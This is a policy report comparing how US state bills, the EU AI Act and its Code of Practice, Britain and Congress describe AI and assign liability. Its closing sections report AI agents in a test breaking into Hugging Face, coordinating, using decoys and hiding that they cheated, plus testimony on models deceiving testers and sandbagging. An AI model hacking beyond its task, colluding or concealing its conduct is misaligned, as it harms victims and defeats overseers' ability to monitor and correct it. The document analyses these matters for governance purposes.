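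Claggett's description of AI seems sincere. He based the difference between people and machines on the belief that God made humans in his own image. He wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) quotes him. His belief may well have led to the rule, but it implies only that some human must answer for the harm. The bill needed separate provisions to settle whether that human is the customer who used the software or the engineer who built it.

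Declaring AI non-sentient also rules out less than it seems to, because sentience is the capacity to feel, and a system can have a tendency to deceive people without feeling anything. Ohio's bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that nobody specifically programmed, though it never uses the term again. The Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1012*, in the version that came out of a Senate committee, includes the idea in a liability rule. Nobody could avoid liability by attributing harm solely to an AI system's "autonomous or emergent behavior". The drafters accepted that AI may do things nobody planned, which is close to the agent frame, and denied only that it feels anything or can take the blame.

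The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* summarises the House's own version. All three texts declare AI non-sentient in nearly the same words, but they differ in what each provision does.

| | Ohio HB 469 | Missouri SB 1012 (Senate committee version) | Missouri House bills (committee version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers first for harm** | Owner or user | Owner or user | Deployer or user |
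| **Who must supervise risky systems** | Owners | Owners and operators | Developers and deployers |
| **Who must show that safety features are adequate** | Owners | Owners | Developers |
| **When developers are liable** | For defects or negligence | For defects or negligence | For defects or negligence, but without punitive damages for negligence if they followed set standards |

Two of the bills put the burden of showing that a system is safe on owners, and the third puts it on developers. The House bills also drop the definition of "owner", including the wording that seems to make every developer an owner. The description of AI stays the same, so these changes did not come from a new view of what AI is.

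None of the three had become law by the summer of 2026. Ohio's bill was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows no committee report. In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola's SB 1012 raised fears that the Trump administration would punish the state by withholding nearly $900 million for rural broadband, Quinn (2026) reported. The Senate passed the bill on 6 May, according to FastDemocracy, but a House committee voted it down six days later. Missouri's other attempts to set guardrails for AI also failed that year, according to KXCV (2026).

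The House committee approved the House bills by 10 votes to 0 and unanimously rejected SB 1012, Nicola's bill, although all of them declared AI non-sentient. By then SB 1012 also contained rules on chatbots and election advertising. The Columbia Missourian reported that opponents complained about the bill's breadth and drafting errors, and none of those it quoted disputed what the bill said about the nature of AI. Legislators could accept the description of AI and still dislike the rules that came with it.

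In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), its testimony against the bill, the industry group NetChoice objected most strongly to a provision that it said would declare AI systems "products" and so expose their makers to product liability. The group argued that AI is unlike ordinary goods because it has "emergent properties" that its creators did not specifically program. Huddleston compared AI to a hammer, which has no such properties, yet that comparison and this testimony both supported an argument against new burdens on the industry.

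Different people wrote the two pieces, four years apart, and AI changed a great deal in between. NetChoice is also a lobby, so its arguments are not evidence of what legislators believe. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if people describe AI in ways that suit the rules they prefer. It also shows that unpredictable behaviour can be used to argue for sparing developers, as Stone's theory suggests when a harm looks like an accident. According to Government Technology, Nicola answered that Missouri would not let anyone say "It's the machine's fault".

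The Regulatory Review criticises such laws for settling a scientific question permanently. It favours laws that expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that require a review when the science changes. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Liability doesn't require sentience, since corporations feel nothing but are legal persons and pay damages. A legislature could therefore stop companies from blaming their software by making the owner or developer liable, without saying whether the machine is sentient.

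### Who answers for a red light

As an example of what a personhood ban should prevent, Maynard described a company that uses AI in self-driving cars and blames a crash on the technology. A car is a useful test because the same kind of software can assist a human driver or replace one.

Suppose two cars run a red light and each injures a cyclist. In the first, a woman at the wheel is supposed to watch the road while software helps her steer and brake. The second is a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel and a passenger in the back. One company developed its software and another runs the taxi service. The table shows who would be legally responsible for each cyclist's injuries under the personhood laws and bills. It omits each state's traffic code, which may have more specific rules.

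| | Car with a human at the wheel | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho and Utah laws** | Not the software; other law decides who else | Not the software; other law decides who else |
| **Ohio HB 469** | The woman, as user; the developer if the software was defective | The taxi company, as owner; the developer if the software was defective |
| **Missouri SB 1012 (Senate committee version)** | The woman, who must also supervise the software; the developer if it was defective | The taxi company, which must also supervise the software; the developer if it was defective |
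| **Missouri House bills (committee version)** | The woman, as user; the developer if the software was defective | The taxi company, as deployer; the developer if the software was defective |

In the Ohio and Missouri bills, responsibility moves from the woman to the taxi company because she could have braked and the passenger could not, although the software is equally non-sentient in both cars. Missouri's Senate bill nearly makes this distinction explicit by defining an operator as someone who "directly uses, runs, controls, or supervises" a system. Ohio's bill never defines "user", so the taxi company could argue that the passenger "directed" the AI by typing in an address, though a court would be unlikely to make him pay for a light he may not have seen.

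A legislature might call the robotaxi's software the "driver" so that the passenger couldn't be treated as the driver. But the software has no money and no licence to lose, so the legislature would still have to choose a company to pay the cyclist. The legislature could also protect the passenger without calling the software a driver, by saying that people who can't control a car aren't legally responsible for how it drives.

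The harder case is a car that drives itself but can ask the person at the wheel to take over. Suppose an alarm sounds two seconds before the car reaches a red light. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 88 feet in that time, and the person has to look up, understand the problem and brake. Many people would blame the company that designed the alarm, but most would expect the person to stop if the warning came 20 seconds ahead, even though the software is the same in both cases, whether the law calls it a tool or a driver.

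## How Europe and Britain matched descriptions of AI to rules

American states that ban AI personhood are rejecting an idea that the European Parliament once took seriously. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" of the people who make, own or use them. It asked the European Commission, which proposes laws for the European Union (EU), to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused.

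If the claim is right, a legislature that stops seeing robots as tools should hold the companies that build them responsible. The Parliament did this in part, suggesting that a robot's trainer should bear more responsibility the longer the training lasted. But it also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund, and electronic personhood could have protected them further. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, causing €200,000 in losses, and the robot's fund holds €50,000. If only the robot is liable, the pedestrian cannot recover the other €150,000 and the manufacturer owes nothing more.

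Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this kind of objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), warning that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter to the Commission saying that the idea overestimated even the most advanced robots and relied too much on science fiction. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies have human beings behind them.

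The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience, and asked for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for those who operate high-risk systems. EU legislators eventually chose to treat AI as a product when setting rules on compensation. A 2024 directive counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

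### From uses to models

The first draft of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, described AI as a tool. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the draft, says AI "should be a tool for people" and addresses the risks of "certain uses". The draft defined AI as software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft banned a few uses and reserved its strictest duties for systems intended for sensitive purposes, such as hiring.

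*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) traces this design to the scandals officials had in mind. Amazon had built a program to screen job applicants. It learned from ten years of mostly male applications to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An algorithm at the Dutch tax authority had wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefits cheats. In both cases AI was a statistical program that an institution used to make decisions about people, so the natural remedies were transparency, human oversight and limits on sensitive uses.

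The texts largely support Boine here, with two qualifications. First, the memorandum also cites an October 2020 call for rules to address the "partially autonomous behaviour" of some systems, so the drafters knew of other descriptions of AI. Second, although a system's purpose triggered the strictest duties, most of those duties fell on its provider, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Europe therefore described AI as a tool but still placed duties on the companies that build it. An employer who bought a biased hiring program would have had some duties, but the program's maker would have had more.

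ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose, so it did not fit this scheme. According to Boine, negotiators had little evidence about the harms of such systems and turned to AI safety researchers, many of whom expected AI to eventually match people at every cognitive task. These researchers relied on "scaling laws", the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and computation. If more capable models are more dangerous, the amount of computation can serve as a proxy for danger.

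The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments comes to 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to 1.8 × 10^25, so its provider must assess systemic risks, test the model against attack, secure it and report serious incidents. The calculation does not take into account how a model behaves, including whether it deceives its testers.

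Boine describes the result as two "paradigms" in one law, which fits the finished text well but is less reliable as an account of how it developed. She places ChatGPT's release during the final three-way negotiations, but those began in June 2023, months after ChatGPT came out. The Council of the European Union, through which national governments negotiate, had addressed general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT, in its *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Successive versions of the law treated the makers of general-purpose AI very differently.

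| Date | Text | Duties of those who make general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | None specific to them |
| November 2021 | Council compromise text | None merely for selling a general system; whoever gave it a regulated purpose would count as its provider |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | High-risk requirements, if the system could serve a high-risk purpose |
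| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk assessment, documentation and registration for foundation models of any size |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports for those with systemic risk |

Officials had drafted the December 2022 position before ChatGPT appeared, so neither the chatbot nor the alarm that followed can explain the first attempt to regulate these companies. Boine's explanation works better for the computation threshold, which negotiators added late. But they could also have copied the idea from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had just used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

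### Definitions and recitals

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) dropped the words "human-defined" from the first draft's definition of AI. In the final definition, an AI system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "varying levels of autonomy". A recital (one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

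The new wording may be much less than a move from the tool frame to the agent frame, though it sounds like one. A shop can intend its chatbot to help customers even though the training process rewarded whichever replies people rated highly, and recognising that difference doesn't require thinking that the chatbot is scheming. The wording may also be borrowed, like the definitions in the American bills, because the drafters wanted to stay close to international definitions and the OECD had removed "human-defined" from its own in November 2023.

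Another problem with the claim is that the new definition covers AI systems, which the Act regulates mainly by use. The developer obligations apply to general-purpose *models*, which the Act defines separately by their ability to perform many different tasks, without mentioning autonomy or objectives. If definitions expressed frames and frames determined rules, the developer obligations should have applied to the systems whose definition mentions autonomy.

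Recital 110, on systemic risk, is better evidence of an agent frame. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. But the same sentence also covers intentional misuse, weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation. The legislators attributed the whole list to "international approaches", so they were reporting other people's concerns as well as expressing their own.

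The final Act still has a recital stating that AI "should serve as a tool for people", nearly the same wording as in 2021, although lawmakers had since added a new set of obligations for developers. A defender of the causal claim could answer that "should" expresses a wish, and that people who fear AI may stop being a tool have the most reason to demand that it remain one. That is a fair reading, but it means the recital can't show whether its drafters saw AI as a tool or an agent.

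### A list of propensities

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written to help companies comply with the Act, contains the plainest statement that models have dispositions. It tells providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to consider a model's "propensities" when they look for systemic risks. It describes these as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", which is almost exactly what this report means by dispositions.

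The Code lists possible sources of risk without claiming that any particular model has them. They include resistance to changes in a model's goals, "power-seeking", "colluding" with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would apply to "similarly situated persons". The list also includes bias, false statements and unreliable performance, which fit a description of AI as a product just as well as one of AI as an agent.

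Other parts of the Code are less cautious in how they describe AI. Its definition of "insider threats" covers "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", which puts a model that copies itself outside the company's systems in the same category as a hostile employee. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, including when the model removed its own weights from secure storage.

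These descriptions affect what companies have to do. Testers must use methods that make a model less likely to deceive them, for instance by recognizing a test and deliberately performing badly. Like SB 53's duty to report deception, this requirement makes no sense for a neutral tool. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), companies must also tell regulators how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank them. That duty suits a system with something like a character, though a regulator could equally want this information to check a product against its specification.

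These rules bind the same companies whether they describe AI as a tool or an agent. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control fits the description of AI as an agent, while the passages on weapons and cyberattacks stress that models may help malicious people, as a powerful tool would. A signatory may not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, although it writes the criteria for that judgment itself. Removing loss of control from the list would cut some tests, but the remaining duties would not move to users.

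The order of events is also evidence that this language did not produce the rule. The Act became law in 2024, and the Code, which legislators did not write, appeared in July 2025. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe themselves as independent and from industry, academia and policymaking. Legislators first decided that developers should manage systemic risk, and specialists who study how models misbehave then described the misbehaviour in detail. Recital 110 shows that legislators were already concerned about control, but the full vocabulary for that concern was developed after the duty was set.

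### Companion chatbots and AI agents

Boine's best argument that descriptions matter is that the Act leaves out the danger posed by companion chatbots such as Character.AI, the service in the *Garcia* lawsuit. These chatbots make no decisions about jobs or loans, so they are not on the list of high-risk uses. They can also run on models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, and perhaps fewer than 10^23, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The danger comes from a design that encourages attachment, and Boine argues that neither of the law's two ideas of AI prepared anyone to look for it.

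The gap is narrower than this suggests. The European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, a press release for the Act's first draft, used chatbots as its example of systems whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine. The final Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities because of their age, if it distorts their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that made a lonely teenager dependent on it might break that rule, but the heavier duties to test a system and manage its risks would probably not apply. Treating the chatbot as a product would have covered the case easily, as it does in some American bills. European officials do not seem to have lacked that concept, since much of the Act is modelled on product safety law. They may not have applied it to companion chatbots because they drafted the Act before these became a scandal.

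In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act has a different problem. It tacitly assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that officials can divide responsibility among companies with distinct roles. AI agents strain all three assumptions. The paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

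The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. This makes sense for a program that recognises images, because someone can compare its answers with the right ones, but there is no set of right answers for running a shop. Selling snacks is also not a high-risk use, and selling car seats probably isn't either, so the accuracy requirement might never have applied to the shop whose AI agent invented a safety certificate. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would narrow this gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider genuinely excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough.

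In this critique, Gardhouse and colleagues plainly do not regard AI agents as ordinary tools, but they don't conclude that developers should carry all the duties. They think some risks are easiest to control in the model, such as its tendency to reproduce sensitive training data. Other risks, they say, arise only after a business connects the model to particular software and accounts, in ways its developer can't fully foresee. They therefore want duties and monitoring along the whole chain.

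For now, the Act's rules for general-purpose models are further along than its rules for uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules for models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. It also prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This prohibition applies to the system, even though the harm begins with a person's request.

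### Did general-purpose models force the change?

An explanation of the EU's developer obligations does not need to mention dispositions. The original draft sorted AI by purpose, and a general-purpose model has no set purpose. A regulator who wants to act before someone builds the model into a product can regulate only its developer.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such rules rely on computation. Hiring programs and credit-scoring programs raise similar questions of fairness, so one set of rules can cover both. A general model may write both children's stories and computer code, and the dangers of these uses have little in common. The uses do share the model's technical properties, such as size and computation, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. The Code's lead drafters, who had written it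 for about five to 15 companies, raised a related concern when they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

A recital in the Act gives a similar reason for binding developers. Providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation because other companies build on those models and need to understand them. A hospital software firm, for example, can't describe training data it has never seen. This reasoning explains the basic duties on general-purpose models well, and it would apply even if a model were perfectly obedient.

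However, it doesn't show that legislators had to bind developers. In November 2021 the Council's negotiators recognised that general-purpose systems had no fixed use, but concluded that the duties should fall on whoever gave such a system a regulated purpose. Wang and colleagues also start from the generality of these models and recommend regulating uses and their effects. General-purpose systems left a gap in a law organised by purpose, and legislators could fill it by placing duties either on developers or on those who decided how the systems were used.

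The additional duties on systemic risk must have had another cause, most likely fear of very capable models. That fear is only partly about dispositions. The threshold selects models for what they may be able to do, and a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous whether it pursues a goal of its own or obeys the wrong person. The timing of the duties also suggests that dispositions were not the main concern. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, and models used only for research and development before that point fall outside the definition. A legislature worried mainly about tendencies acquired in training would have wanted to reach models earlier, as California did when it covered developers' internal use. The Code partly does this by calling for risk assessment throughout development, but companies can comply in another way.

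### Britain regulates uses

Britain was dealing with the same models at the same time but did not impose binding rules on their developers. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, *A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, which defined AI by its adaptivity and autonomy. The paper explained that some systems can make decisions that no human expressly intended or continues to control, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for the results.

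The white paper promised to regulate "the use – not the technology", although the government's starting point might have suggested duties for developers. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and workplace safety, would apply five broad principles in their own fields, at first without any new legal duty to do so. For example, the paper said that a chatbot that sorts customers' questions for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients.

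This counts as an imperfect mismatch. Autonomy can mean only that people have handed over a task, which fits the tool frame. But the white paper also described results that nobody intended, and it treated them as a reason to give regulators flexibility. This was consistent in a sense, because if no one can predict what a system will do, it may be sensible to wait and see where it does harm. A hospital regulator will also notice a dangerous diagnosis sooner than a new AI agency would.

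In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government acknowledged that organisations using highly capable general-purpose systems might be badly placed to find and reduce the risks, and that new responsibilities for developers might work better. It expected every country to need legislation eventually. The government had hardly changed its description of AI in a year. It was reconsidering its approach because its view of who could prevent the harm had changed, which is the reasoning of the least-cost avoider.

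Britain created an institute to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. The EU Code's drafters admired its ability to hire experts, noting in their statement for the Commission that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute lets the government look for dangerous dispositions in models but does not oblige companies to remove them. In July 2024 Keir Starmer's government promised a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law followed.

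In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, used much stronger language. He argued that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that systems might soon be improving themselves without human direction. This comes close to describing AI as an agent. But his argument is partly a demand, like the EU's statement that AI "should" be a tool, and someone who thinks AI is still a tool could agree with it.

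The measures that came with this language were mostly diplomatic. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. At home, he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

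The delay may be because most of the leading models come from American companies, some of which might release their models elsewhere if British law were too strict. The EU took that risk by applying its Act to providers wherever they are based, but its market is much larger. If the compact succeeds, governments would probably have to require disclosure and independent checks from developers, as the claim predicts for this kind of language. But they could just as easily make human oversight a duty of the hospitals, banks and armies that use AI.

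## What changed in Congress after the July 2026 break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The company had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. According to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, about 700 took part in the break-in, and the agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

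If descriptions influence rules, lawmakers who began describing AI as an agent after news of the break-ins should also have begun proposing new duties for developers.

OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the incident does little to separate users' duties from developers' duties. A lawmaker who sees AI as a tool could blame OpenAI for using it carelessly, and one who sees AI as an agent could blame OpenAI for training it badly. A lawmaker who asked only who could most easily have prevented the harm would also name OpenAI. Proposals for firms that only build agents or only run them are therefore better evidence of how lawmakers' descriptions of AI relate to their rules than calls to punish OpenAI are.

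### July to mid-September

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the break-in at a telecommunications hearing on 30 July. In the committee's transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), she worried about what "malign actors" might do with AI, including designing new pathogens, which describes AI as a tool. Moments later, she contrasted ordinary buggy software with "software that writes itself, goes and attacks systems", which comes close to describing AI as an agent.

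Cantwell agreed with a witness who wanted regulation instead of "self-certification" by companies, but she did not say what the regulation should require. She suggested looking at how earlier non-proliferation regimes had worked. Those regimes control who can obtain something dangerous, so they suit AI described as a tool at least as well as AI described as an agent.

On 4 August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats questioned the Trump administration about its oversight of frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, the government reviewed such models before release only if companies volunteered. The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) criticizes unpredictable decisions and opaque standards, which a senator could do whether they saw AI as a tool or an agent.

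Senator Richard Blumenthal used much stronger language about the machines. In a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the agents had "displayed a concern about being caught" and had planned for some of them to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. He also blamed the company, writing that it had reportedly limited an independent audit of the incident and had since released GPT-6 Astra, a model it admitted was "less monitorable".

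Deborah Stone's theory of causal stories predicts that a lawmaker needs this second part. If the agents had simply run amok, OpenAI could have called the break-in an accident. Most of Blumenthal's seven questions to Altman were about OpenAI's conduct, such as when it learned of the agents' activity and why it released the new model anyway. His remedy was mandatory independent auditing, which he said his Risk Evaluation Act would require. He had introduced that bill almost a year earlier.

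Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation at about the same time. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connects it to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that leading companies know AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly expressed such fears that week.

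Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting their own AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that the draft would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators may have begun work before July, so the power to block models may not be a response to the break-ins.

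The next day Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender reports that the employees' warnings also revived other proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were promoting a bill to make AI companies build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate.

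The Republican leadership did not share this urgency. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November elections. President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives, and the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence". It also published safety commitments that the executives had signed, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under the commitments, every company was "responsible for developing its own technology safely". They also listed controls and audits that companies should adopt.

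These commitments put responsibility on developers. If the claim is right, lawmakers who see AI as an agent would do the same. Yet the president who promoted the commitments had dismissed the fear of runaway AI two weeks earlier. By late September, the White House and its critics in Congress agreed that developers should control their own systems. They disagreed about whether the law should require it, and a person's view of AI as a tool or an agent does little to settle that disagreement.

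LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the commitments as a voluntary testing regime. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment, but no description of the document suggests it would be fined.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, held his hearing the following afternoon. The committee's page for the hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists five witnesses. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings" with members of both parties in recent weeks.

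The hearing's title described AI as an agent, but its chairman, Hawley, mostly described it as a product. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents. He argued that if a company makes such a product recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Liu quotes a shorter version: "if you break it, you pay for it." Hawley also told the subcommittee he was unsure that AI would lead to human extinction, but his argument for liability did not depend on that.

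He mocked AI executives for announcing that "our product is out of control" and then denying responsibility for it, LaCasse reports. He also accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law and a chance to write their own regulations. The joke describes AI as both a product and an agent. These descriptions are compatible, since a car with a jammed accelerator is also out of control and people still hold its maker responsible.

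Several witnesses went much further in describing AI as an agent. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he describes models that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals". He told senators that models were getting better at noticing when somebody was testing them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months", meaning that researchers had already seen it.

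Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a company develops a model. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, said the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal the agents had pursued. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he called for companies to disclose more about incidents and frontier models' capabilities.

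Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, was worried about a later stage. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he gave a 50% chance that AI systems will be able to carry out the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. People would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI to explain what it was doing. He asked for rules requiring developers to share their incident logs with outsiders and disclose how much computing power they use to control their models. He also suggested requiring them to devote less computing power to AI that improves itself.

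Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described AI as much closer to a tool. He said it was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attackers, though not necessarily inventing new attacks. In his example, an AI system guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette wanted better sharing of information about attacks and a clear federal contact for utilities. These measures would help defenders but put no duty on the attacker or the model's developer.

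The witnesses' descriptions therefore fit their remedies fairly well. Those who talked about models' goals wanted duties on developers, and the one who talked about attackers did not. But the witnesses' jobs could explain both their descriptions and their remedies. Apollo evaluates models for scheming and offers a monitoring product, so compulsory evaluations would probably bring it work. Dragos protects industrial systems. Research on instrument constituencies would lead one to expect this link between witnesses' work and their proposals.

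### Senators with the same evidence

The senators heard the same testimony and responded much as their parties had before. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and said the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, raised concerns about fraud and harm to children, then asked about transparency and incident reporting.

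Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews, according to Roll Call. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough and might be "empty declarations". Blumenthal asked colleagues to support the Risk Evaluation Act. Positions did not always follow party lines, however. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could help China, while Hawley wanted more regulation than most of his fellow Republicans.

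Gallego questioned the assumption behind the argument about China, doubting that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. His objection was about Beijing's behavior, so the senators who disagreed with him could still have accepted everything Hobbhahn said about scheming.

The Republican argument had changed little since the House hearing of June 2025, when the only evidence of models acting against people came from tests. By September 2026 agents had attacked real companies, but Ernst and Scott still put the race with China first. Better evidence that AI can act as an agent did not by itself lead them to support duties for developers.

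### Hacking without a hacker

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained a legal problem that describing AI as an agent can make worse. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. But no human at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone.

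To show how strange this result is, Ohm proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The edited report, he said, would read like an indictment with the defendant's own "confession of guilt". The substitution describes the agents as though they were people, but it directs attention to the company, since employers often answer for what employees do at work.

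Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current hacking law for such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, thought prosecutors might have an argument after repeated incidents. He said the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they might, but no company could say that after "a second or third or fourth" case.

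In Kajunju's argument, descriptions of AI help determine who is responsible. Suppose a company's agents break into a supplier's computers during a routine test. The company can call this a freak accident if nobody has seen AI do it before. But if researchers have published evidence that such models tend to hack when a task is difficult, the company knew about the danger and ran the test anyway. Evidence of this tendency makes it easier to prove what the developer knew, so a lawmaker who stresses the tendency strengthens the case against the developer.

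Describing AI as an agent can also help the defence. A company charged under the present law could argue that the agents acted without instructions, so no human had the necessary intent. Lawmakers who want to use this description against developers therefore need a rule that applies even if no human intended to hack.

Ohm suggested letting victims of an AI agent's cyberattack sue its developers and deployers. He also wanted strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He thought existing state laws on negligence and defective products, and federal law against unfair business practices, might already cover some cases. But he expected years of confusing court decisions if Congress relied on those laws.

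### The new liability bills

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Two days earlier, Hawley had said the plan would hold makers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

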